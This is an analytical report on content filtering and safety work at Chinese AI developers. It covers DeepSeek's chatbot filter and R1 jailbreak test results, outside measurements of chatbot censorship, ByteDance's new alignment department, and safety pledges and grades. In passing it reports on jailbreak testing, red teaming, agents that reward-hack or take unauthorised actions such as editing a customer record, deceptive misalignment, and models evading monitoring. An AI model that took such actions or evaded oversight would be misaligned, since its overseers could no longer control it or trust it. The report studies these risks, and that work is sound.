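Alibaba's double role also affects its interests in regulation. A company that only sells filters gains from stricter requirements, but Alibaba's own models also have to meet them. In 2024 it argued for looser controls on training data and more emphasis on what models produce, which would reduce the burden on its developers and increase reliance on the kind of filter its cloud division sells. Alibaba would profit from these changes whether or not its argument is right, though it may be right, because a filter can block a forbidden answer without making the model less knowledgeable.

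## DeepSeek's in-house filter and measurements of blocking in Chinese chatbots

DeepSeek checks conversations in its chatbot with a keyword list and one of its own language models. It disclosed this design in September 2025, when Nature published the company's paper on R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released with open weights in January. The team added details about R1's training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The published material describes the model's safety training and the external filter, and gives test results with and without the filter.

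### How the filter works

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a keyword list. DeepSeek describes the list only as common terms from "ethical and safety scenarios".
2. If a keyword matches, the software puts the question and the answer into a standard set of instructions and sends them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. Other exchanges skip this review.
3. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the numbers of any rules the answer breaks.
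4. Depending on the result, the service withdraws the exchange or leaves it alone.

As in NetEase Yidun's funnel, the large model reviews only what a less compute-intensive check flags. But DeepSeek applies the list only to the question, so a harmless question that produces a forbidden answer would not reach V3.

DeepSeek published the instructions in full. They contain 11 rules, many of them common in content moderation, such as bans on pornography, discrimination and advice on crime. Others address problems specific to chatbots, such as promising to phone someone or send an email when the chatbot cannot do so. The chatbot also may not predict earthquakes or stock market crashes in the next six months. If a user asks whether an earthquake will hit Chengdu this winter and R1 answers that one is likely, the word "earthquake" could trigger a review, and V3 should then report a breach of the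 rule against causing panic.

One rule in the instructions requires answers to follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", but the instructions do not mention the Communist Party, its leaders or Taiwan. V3 would have to infer what Chinese law forbids, unless the keyword list or some undisclosed check does most of the political filtering.

The rule on illegal activity covers weapons, "controlled biochemicals" and hacking, alongside gambling and online fraud. DeepSeek's filter is therefore meant to stop some requests that could lead to catastrophic misuse. None of the rules covers loss of control over AI.

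### Safety training inside R1

The filter is separate from what R1 learned in training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety reward model, which scores answers so that R1 can learn to produce safer ones. DeepSeek trained the reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under preset guidelines. The reward model scores R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, since harmful material can appear in either.

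DeepSeek used about 17 times as many safety examples as the 6,200 implied by the later national annotation standard, but it used them to train a scoring model rather than to show R1 good answers directly.

In the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. More steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers.

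### Test results with and without the filter

For its main safety test, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined them with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232 templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

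| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
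| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

The filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers to direct questions. Refusals rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe answers fell by 16.7, so the filter also replaced safe answers with refusals on about 5 in every 100 questions. That rate could be quite different in ordinary use, because these questions were all about risky subjects.

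The filter had a much larger effect on jailbreaks, removing about 95% of R1's unsafe answers. This may be because jailbreak prompts are longer and more likely to contain a listed keyword. Most of the improvement came from refusals, but refusing a jailbreak does a company less harm than refusing an honest question.

R1's rate of 25.2% without the filter is well above the 10% of bad answers that the national standard allows a model before filtering. However, this does not establish that R1 would fail the official test, because DeepSeek's questions cover different subjects and GPT-4o did not judge answers by the standard's 31 risks.

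Only one of the 28 subjects, threats to national security, is plainly about the state, so the results provide little evidence of how well the filter enforces political censorship. Biological and chemical weapons have no separate subject, so the results also don't show how R1 handles them.

DeepSeek also reports results on six public benchmarks. R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, on which R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. For each of the other five, DeepSeek gives only one figure. The company says the low HarmBench score arose because R1 failed to refuse copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". DeepSeek counted automatic refusals as safe on these benchmarks, so the scores with the filter do not measure how useful the service remained.

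A third test covered 50 languages. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points without the filter and 85.9% with it. These are the results for four languages spoken by minorities in China:

| Language | R1 without filter | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 73.1% | 84.9% |
| Mongolian | 71.0% | 83.7% |
| Tibetan | 82.2% | 89.8% |
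| Uyghur | 72.1% | 82.8% |

By this measure, R1 was not much worse in these languages than in others. This seems to conflict with Lopez's finding that models would write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, though the scoring may explain part of the difference. A model that refused every question would score 80%, higher than R1's average without the filter, so a model can score well without understanding the questions. DeepSeek also used only a sample of the questions for less common languages.

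DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a similar filter. Without one, their users get the unfiltered model, shown in the first row of the main table.

### The models that replaced R1

DeepSeek has released several newer models since R1. It updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. In April 2026 it published a preview of V4 with open weights, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). The finished V4-Pro followed in August and runs in DeepSeek's app, on its website and through its API, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). The newest release is a version of V4.1-Flash from October.

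Unlike the R1 paper, the V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) reports no safety test results and does not describe a filter. It covers the model's architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, including efforts to remove personal information. R1's figures are weak evidence about the current service because both the main model and the reviewing model may have changed.

On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek (2026) also made its filter available to other companies when it began offering functions from its app to outside developers, including checks on user inputs and model answers. The checks return a refusal signal when they detect a risk, and developers must switch them on in any app that is open to the public. These developers remain responsible for moderation, registering the model where the rules require it, and labelling AI-generated content. DeepSeek now supplies filtering as well as models,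 as Alibaba does, but its announcement gives no error rates or list of risks.

### Measuring five chatbots from outside

Researchers can also learn about filters by observing live services. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper at the computer security conference NDSS 2026. DeepSeek's chatbot ran V3 rather than R1 in these tests.

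The team worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for 240 versions in all. An automated browser typed each version into a new chat, with web search available, and repeated the whole set five times on every service.

The team recorded the data passing between the browser and each company's server and compared it with what appeared on the screen. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sent explicit error codes when they blocked something. DeepSeek's code gave "content_filter" as the reason an answer had ended. Blocking was harder to identify in Doubao and Baidu-Chat, so the team looked for other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a new topic, a fixed refusal message or an answer that the browser received but did not fully display.

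This table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five tries, and where most of its blocks occurred:

| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Question (74%) |
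| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Question (89%) |

The amount of blocking varied widely between services, even though the companies answer to the same regulator. Over all three versions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14. The language of the question mattered much less than the service, although Qwen blocked noticeably more in Chinese than in English. But Qwen also blocked two of three English questions about disputed sovereignty before answering, and usually gave full answers to the same two in Chinese.

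Some services also blocked at the search stage. Kimi blocked 121 times (32% of its blocks) after finding web pages but before starting to answer. Baidu-Chat blocked 69 times after a search and another 38 times before the search returned any results.

DeepSeek searched the web for only about 15% of the questions it did not block immediately. It gave an unblocked answer 22% of the time when it completed a search, compared with 88% when it skipped the search. Web pages may have brought forbidden facts into its answers, or it may have searched more often when the questions were most sensitive. It is unclear from the study how much each contributed to the difference. Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the services' search results, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, are inaccessible in mainland China.

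All these figures come from questions chosen to provoke censorship, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would be blocked. The team also did not test from mainland China. Smaller checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found that blocking worked the same way, but users in Beijing might still face stricter censorship.

### Why an answer can appear and then vanish

If a service shows an answer while the model is still generating it, the filter may find something forbidden after the user has read the first few sentences. The server then sends an error, and the browser replaces the answer with a fixed message.

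Ablove and colleagues saw this happen on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. In one test, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping when asked who leads China. The server sent the answer to the browser, but the user ended up with a content warning. On DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the filter often triggered near the end of an answer.

The vanishing answer is good evidence of two separate layers, because the model's training had not stopped it from writing about Xi and a later check removed what it wrote. The results of repeated tries also suggest two layers. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions before answering in all five tries. They blocked answers much less consistently. By the study's count, only 29 of the 349 queries that ever had an answer blocked had one blocked every time.

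A filter on questions checks the same words each time a question is repeated, but a filter on answers may not, because the model can write a different answer in every chat. Suppose a model mentions a forbidden fact in 60% of its answers to a question and the filter catches every mention. Five tries will then produce at least one block about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), but five blocks in a row only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The table of blocked questions counts any question blocked at least once, so it makes blocking look more frequent than it would in a single chat. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but its 504 blocks were 42% of all its tests.

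The consistent blocks on questions do not prove that these services use keyword lists, since a classification model can also give the same result every time it reads the same text. They do show that DeepSeek's published design was incomplete, at least for the service as it ran in March 2025. In that design, the review happens after the model has answered, but the live chatbot also rejected some questions before the model wrote anything, including one about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

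Some refusals seemed to come from the models themselves. DeepSeek gave the same short apology 36 times without any blocking signal, including in reply to a question about the Great Leap Forward. The researchers attribute such refusals to the model's training, partly because they were inconsistent, occurring in three of five tries on average. This is plausible, but a hidden filter that returned a fixed apology could look much the same from outside.

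Training can also lead a chatbot to change its answer rather than refuse, which is harder to notice. The researchers asked Qwen five times why the foreign minister Qin Gang lost his job. One answer described his removal as a normal rotation of officials, while the other four mentioned his dismissal and reports of an affair.

A study that counts only blocks misses inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu examined what models said when asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every non-Chinese model. About 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts or got them wrong. One Chinese model, which the researchers do not name, described the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. A filter that only blocks answers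 could not have produced this error. The model may have learned to avoid accurate answers about Liu, or it may never have learned who he was.

Pan and Xu's 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek is close to the 37% of questions that it blocked at least once in the NDSS study, but the two figures measure different things. Pan and Xu used different questions and counted refused responses, and their method cannot distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by a filter. Doubao may have had few blocks because its model already avoids the forbidden facts, so the low count does not show that it answers political questions freely.

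### Built in-house or bought

Outside tests are much better at detecting a filter than at identifying who made it. A chatbot company normally calls a vendor's filter from its own servers, so the user's browser receives only the result. The company can also replace the vendor's error code with its own.

DeepSeek is the clearest case because it disclosed that its own V3 model does the reviewing. That stage is therefore in-house, but the keyword list could still include terms from a vendor or agency.

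Qwen's chatbot probably uses Alibaba's own filtering system, or at least shares part of it. The chatbot returned the error code "data-inspection-failed" for blocked content, and the paid filter that Alibaba Cloud offers with its models returns "DataInspectionFailed". The wording of the warnings is also nearly identical.

The origin of the filters in Kimi, Doubao and Baidu-Chat is less clear. Ablove and colleagues found a risk field in Doubao's data with values from 0 to 13, and every blocked case had one of four values. This suggests that ByteDance's service sorts conversations by type of risk, but it does not show whether ByteDance wrote the software that does it. ByteDance and Baidu already moderated their own platforms, so they have less reason to buy a filter than a start-up like Moonshot does.

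The study found that DeepSeek and Kimi both sent usage data, including user and session identifiers, to a monitoring service from Volcengine, a ByteDance subsidiary. Kimi also sent some data to Baidu's web statistics service. These links show that chatbot companies buy services from their competitors, but they are not evidence that ByteDance or Baidu filters Kimi's answers.

Comparing what the services block does not establish whether they share a vendor either. Four of them rejected the same Tiananmen question in Chinese, but any company following Chinese censorship rules would probably do the same. Different results do not rule out a shared vendor, because customers can choose different settings. Better evidence would be several chatbots making the same unusual mistake, or starting to block an obscure new phrase within minutes of each other. But a shared official instruction could also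 explain the timing, so contracts or company statements would be more reliable.

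## ByteDance's data and security department and its separate alignment team

ByteDance set up two departments in 2026 with some responsibility for AI *anquan*. One is a large data department that also tests models for harmful content. The other is an alignment department that researches the behaviour of AI agents and catastrophic risks. The press reported on the first in August and the second in October.

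| | Data department | Alignment department |
|---|---|---|
| Name in ByteDance's English job ads | AI Data & Safety | Seed Model–Alignment & Preparedness |
| Place in the company | Top-level unit, alongside Seed | Inside Seed, ByteDance's AI research lab |
| Head | Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei) | Yan Lin |
| Head reports to | Not reported | Wu Yonghui, head of Seed |
| Origin | A global data team from 2023, joined by other data teams | Seed's Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team |
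| Staff | Around 1,000 | Not reported; 10 new posts advertised |

### The data department

Most of what is known about the data department comes from unnamed people who spoke to 36Kr. ByteDance did not respond to 36Kr's questions. According to KrASIA, which publishes 36Kr's articles in English, Wang previously headed platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

The department grew out of a team that Fu Yue, one of TikTok's founding members, set up in 2023 with about 100 people. The team first supported overseas products such as TikTok and Dola, the international version of Doubao. It later took over buying and quality-checking data for Seed's models. In early June 2026 ByteDance began combining the team with data teams elsewhere in the company, and was still settling the structure when 36Kr published its article.

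The department supplies data for all of ByteDance's foundation models, including those for text, images, audio and video. Its staff set quality standards, find and buy data, clean it, and evaluate the results. They also use software to generate training material, known as synthetic data. ByteDance needs a lot of data partly because Seed refuses to train its models on the outputs of stronger ones, a common shortcut called distillation.

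The staff figure of 1,000 is approximate. 36Kr also reports that more than 1,000 people at ByteDance evaluated data for a single product, the video generator Seedance. Many of those people presumably worked in other departments or for contractors. Nobody has reported how many of the department's staff work on safety.

### What "security" covers

KrASIA translates the *anquan* in the department's name as "security", while TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, uses "safety". ByteDance also uses "safety" in English. 36Kr mentions security and compliance staff in the 2023 team but otherwise says little about what this part of the department does.

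ByteDance's ad for a *Model Safety Analyst* in Singapore lists safety evaluation, safety training and policy research. Staff test Seed's models by red teaming, which means trying to get harmful output, and write policies that comply with "global and regional standards". ByteDance warns applicants that they may see hate speech, self-harm, violence and material about child safety.

In this invented example, the department finds and fixes a weakness in a voice assistant:

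1. Evaluators find that the assistant refuses typed requests for ways to self-harm, but answers some of the same requests when a user speaks them.
2. Analysts look through the failures and find that most involve slang or a whispering voice.
3. The data team generates thousands of similar recordings and pairs them with safe answers.
4. Seed trains the model on the new examples, and the evaluators test it again with recordings it has not heard.

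This work began before the department existed. ByteDance advertised for a red-teaming analyst on its Global Data team in June 2025 (*Seed LLM Global Data*, 2025). In another ad for that team, it described designing safety evaluations in much the same words as it later used for the Model Safety Analyst, so at least this part of the department appears to be an existing team that was renamed.

The ads do not mention Chinese filings or political content, but they are for international jobs, so they reveal little about who keeps Doubao within Chinese political rules. Those staff could work in the data department's Chinese offices or in a separate compliance team.

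### The alignment department

On 13 October The Paper, a state-backed newspaper in Shanghai, reported on an internal Seed email announcing the alignment department. *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) describes the report in detail. The department will write rules for how models should behave, test their safety, train them to follow human intentions, and build protective and monitoring systems. It aims to make AI agents safer and to prevent risks from advanced capabilities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

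The main facts are well supported. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine that obtained information from ByteDance, also names Yan as head, reporting to Wu. *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (吕, 2026), a Yicai news item, gives the same names and the same two merged teams. ByteDance publicly confirmed the department on 14 October, when Seed published a recruitment post. Reuters covered the post in a story that AsiaOne published as *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

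ByteDance's English ad for the department's researchers includes CBRN and cybersecurity. The researchers are to work with outside specialists to test for dangerous capabilities, study possible threats and build safeguards. Neither Reuters nor 凤凰网's account of the recruitment post, *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026), mentions CBRN.

The ad puts more emphasis on controlling agents while they use tools, run code and carry out long tasks. ByteDance wants researchers to reduce deception, unauthorised actions and reward hacking. For example, a company might ask an agent to fix a billing error when the quickest way is to edit a customer record it is not allowed to change. If researchers reward the agent only for fixing the error, it may learn to edit the record. They can instead penalise the unauthorised change and reward the agent for stopping to ask permission. They then have to check that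 it behaves the same way in other tasks, such as booking travel or managing a server.

A content filter would probably miss this kind of failure, because the agent might never write a forbidden word. ByteDance therefore wants to monitor the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the model's internal activity, as well as its inputs and outputs. It also wants researchers to measure how easily a model could evade the monitoring and how much it would cost.

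### Ten researchers

The ten new posts are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. They add to the staff who transferred from the Responsible AI and Chat teams, so the ten posts alone should not be compared with the data department's 1,000 people. The hiring drive is still small for Seed, which had nearly 100 open jobs in the United States alone in February, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026).

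However, ByteDance is offering high pay, with an advertised base salary of $254,400 to $588,000 a year for a US post, before bonuses and shares. A technical policy researcher working on AI risks in TikTok's Trust & Safety department would get $93,600 to $220,400. Most of the difference probably reflects what companies have to pay machine-learning researchers, rather than how much ByteDance values each kind of safety work.

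Seed also promised the department computing power, which Reuters describes as comparable to what frontier-model teams get. In the vaguer Chinese wording quoted by 凤凰网, the resources "match" frontier model research. Seed has not published an amount.

### The "first in China" claim

Several articles describe Seed as the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department, but they are not independent confirmations. 杨 got the claim from The Paper, while IT之家's *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) credits Sina Tech but uses almost identical wording. Reuters and Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* also attribute it to The Paper. The claim probably came from ByteDance itself, since *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险*, an article in the state-run financial newspaper 证券时报, attributes it to the company.

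The claim may be true, but it is hard to check because Chinese AI companies rarely publish detailed organisation charts. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as a frontier lab and a separate department. Alibaba-AAIG, for example, builds guard models at Alibaba but is a different team from Qwen. Shanghai AI Laboratory studies AI safety and trains large models, but it is a state-backed research institute rather than a company. Reuters more cautiously called the announcement "a rare public disclosure" by a major Chinese developer.

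ByteDance said its separate alignment team was a first because most safety and alignment work by Chinese model teams had previously been part of their companies' general safety and compliance systems, according to 证券时报. If so, the same departments often handled both content security and alignment. But "safety and alignment" could mean little more than training a chatbot to avoid forbidden answers, so the statement is weak evidence that compliance departments worked on catastrophic risks. ByteDance also has an interest in making its competitors look less advanced.

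### New work or old work reorganised

ByteDance's job ads give some idea of what its teams did before October and which risks they covered:

| Team | Work described in the ads | Catastrophic risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Seed Global Data, before the reorganisation | Safety evaluations and synthetic safety data | None |
| AI Data & Safety | Safety evaluations, red teaming, training and policy | None |
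| Trust & Safety's AI Content Red Team | Attacks on ByteDance's models and products | None |
| TikTok's Responsible AI Policy team | Safety policies, evaluation criteria and launch reviews | Loss of control, deceptive misalignment |
| Seed Responsible AI, before the merger | Research on safe and trustworthy models and agents | None |
| Alignment & Preparedness | Agent training, dangerous-capability tests and monitoring | CBRN, cyberattacks, deception, unauthorised actions |

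Some of the alignment department's work is not new. ByteDance was already advertising for researchers to make agents and foundation models safer when the Responsible AI team was separate, and Yan had led alignment for Doubao's models in recent years. Caixin explains that alignment affects the quality and values of a chatbot's answers, as well as whether they comply with the rules. Yan, who is now responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse, therefore comes from work that overlaps with content security.

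The TikTok job ad, which was online before October, is the best evidence that content-moderation staff already had some responsibility for catastrophic risks. TikTok wanted a researcher to write policies on loss of control and on "deceptive misalignment", in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' goals. The job was in a department that mainly deals with harmful posts and videos. But writing a policy on deception is different from training a model not to deceive, and the ad does not prove that TikTok hired anyone or completed the work.

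CBRN looks more like a new responsibility. None of the older teams' job ads mention it, including ByteDance's ad for its content red team, which does mention deepfakes and coordinated abuse. This evidence is only suggestive, because short job descriptions leave out many tasks and a company may not want to advertise tests involving weapons. ByteDance may have tested its models for such risks without announcing it.

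The October change looks like a reorganisation of Seed's existing researchers that added staff and made responsibility for dangerous capabilities clearer. It does not show that ByteDance's compliance staff had been doing this work, or that nobody had. The reported transfers came from the Responsible AI and Chat teams. There are no reports of anyone moving from the data department or Trust & Safety, so those two groups have presumably continued testing for harmful content.

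The two kinds of work also require different qualifications. For the Model Safety Analyst, ByteDance prefers a degree in a subject such as public policy, law or philosophy, and treats coding as a bonus. The alignment researchers must be able to train models and run experiments. A content reviewer could not easily become an alignment researcher, although both departments could use the same testing software and some of the same safety data.

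Business needs can explain much of the reorganisation. In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 郑 points out that Seed2.1, released in June, can work with files, use tools and write code. Doubao had 382 million active users that month, according to the research company QuestMobile. Chinese regulators had also issued guidance in May that agents must not act beyond what their users have authorised. ByteDance would therefore have good reasons to improve its agents' behaviour even if it were not worried about catastrophic risks, though these reasons do less to explain its interest in CBRN.

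### Who can stop a release

The alignment department is inside Seed, which gives it direct access to the people who train the models. If its researchers find that an agent ignores instructions to stop, they can change the training instead of adding a filter afterwards. But the department reports to Wu, who is also responsible for producing competitive models. A safety test that delayed a release would create a conflict for Wu, and there is no public rule for resolving it.

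郑 notes that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. The job ad describes its role as providing evidence to "guide development and deployment decisions", which sounds more like advice than a veto. The data department is outside Seed but supplies its training data. It is also not known whether the data department can stop a release.

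The alignment department appears to have announced no hires and published no papers or evaluations by early December. ByteDance Seed was still advertising the ten posts on its careers page in mid-November, though some may already have been filled. Less than two months had passed since the announcement, too little time to finish most new research projects. A better early sign would be a safety report published with one of Seed's next models, especially if it included CBRN results and explained how they affected the release.

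## What Chinese developers have disclosed about catastrophic-risk work

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety, reviewed the disclosures of ten leading Chinese AI developers for a July 2026 report. According to The Cognitive Revolution, five had recently published a safety evaluation with a new model, though not with every release.

The podcast's host compared these evaluations to the model cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but did not name the five companies or describe what they had tested. A company could have been counted for testing only hate speech and self-harm. So at most five of the ten, and possibly far fewer, had released a recent model with results on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. DeepSeek's R1 paper, for example, has no separate results for biological or chemical weapons, and its V4 model card has no safety results.

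Some disclosures bear on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers about "misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents.

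Much less is public about work on CBRN risks. ByteDance's new alignment team plans to test for them but appears to have published nothing yet. The Cognitive Revolution's host met senior leaders of another large Chinese technology company, including its general counsel and head of AI security, who insisted they cared about catastrophic risks such as CBRN. They also had an AI agent that sent them a daily report on the American debate about AI safety. This suggests real interest, but the host did not name the company, and what executives tell foreign visitors is weak evidence of what their staff test.

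### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Chinese developers have twice promised to do more. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Scott Singer, Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2025). Companies that signed agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, how they would test for them and what they would do if a model came too close to posing one.

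By November 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had such a framework, and the number had more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). At about the same time, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek by June 2026, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution still described the Chinese frameworks as missing that summer. No Chinese signatory appears to have published one since.

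The one prominent Chinese framework for catastrophic risk comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published it with Concordia in July 2025 along with results from their own risk evaluations. It gives companies a detailed Chinese example to follow, and its publication suggests that officials do not object to such documents in principle, but it does not commit any commercial developer to anything.

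### The pledge by 17 companies

The other promise is a set of safety commitments released in December 2024 by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the Chinese state think tank CAICT. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu and a ByteDance subsidiary. According to AI Frontiers, the text closely resembles the Seoul commitments.

Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. Chinese institutions had launched the association at the Paris AI summit in February, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported. The new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not join the second round, and its reasons are not public.

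Observers disagree about what the companies were promising. Singer sees a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that the signatories meant something closer to the state's version of *anquan*, in which political security comes first. Ten of the 17 had input into the national standard with the 31 risks, and its draft had been public since early 2024, so all 17 knew when they signed what officials expected.

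Colville also examined sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process had helped write. In these questions, advocating human rights can be a threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. The R1 answer came through an outside provider, so it probably resulted from DeepSeek's training rather than the filter in its app.

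This is good evidence that the signatories enforce political rules in the name of safety, but weaker evidence about the rest of the pledge. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in China has to follow the content standard, and has good reason to help write it, whatever it thinks about biological weapons. Singer's reading relies on the wording of the pledge, but Chinese companies had already signed similar wording in Seoul without carrying it out.

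### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two releases in 2026 are better evidence, because the developers accepted a cost. Both concerned hacking.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. It was nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and the reported vulnerabilities included some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai usually benefits from publishing weights quickly, since developers can then build on its models. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

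A staged release lets the developer offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and suspend accounts, while software maintainers fix the flaws that the model finds. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. But the protection from a staged release is temporary, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

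Z.ai argued that open models help defenders as well as attackers. In a recent example, the AI platform Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. Strict refusals can therefore leave the victim of an attack with fewer tools, at least until developers can reliably recognise defenders.

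Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

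Removing the data suits an open-weight model better than adding a filter, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. They can also train away the model's refusals fairly easily. Restoring missing skills would be harder, although someone with enough hacking data and computing power could try.

The comparison with an unfiltered version isolates the effect of the measures, but it is less clear how much they improved safety. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. This would matter a lot in an attack with several steps that all had to work. With five independent steps, the chance of completing the attack would fall from about 61% to 35%. But an attacker who could retry a failed step would lose little, since two independent attempts, each with an 81% chance of success, give about a 96% chance that at least one works.

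K3.1 Pro also remained better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a limit that allows it to publish more capable weights as other models improve.

The week before, China had proposed a ban on exporting technology for generating malware with AI. The proposal does not easily explain Moonshot's decision, because the company had to choose its training data before it trained the model, though it may have known what officials were planning. The content standard also gave Moonshot no reason to weaken the model. Moonshot has therefore spent money and given up performance on at least one safety problem besides political censorship.

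### Grades from the AI Safety Index

Outside organisations have tried to compare developers more systematically. For the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, benchmark results and answers to a survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and their grades were then averaged.

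These are the results for the three Chinese companies and two American ones:

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | B+ |
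| Overall score (maximum 4.3) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 1.32 | 2.66 |

The French company Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33. Elon Musk's xAI, at 0.65, also scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

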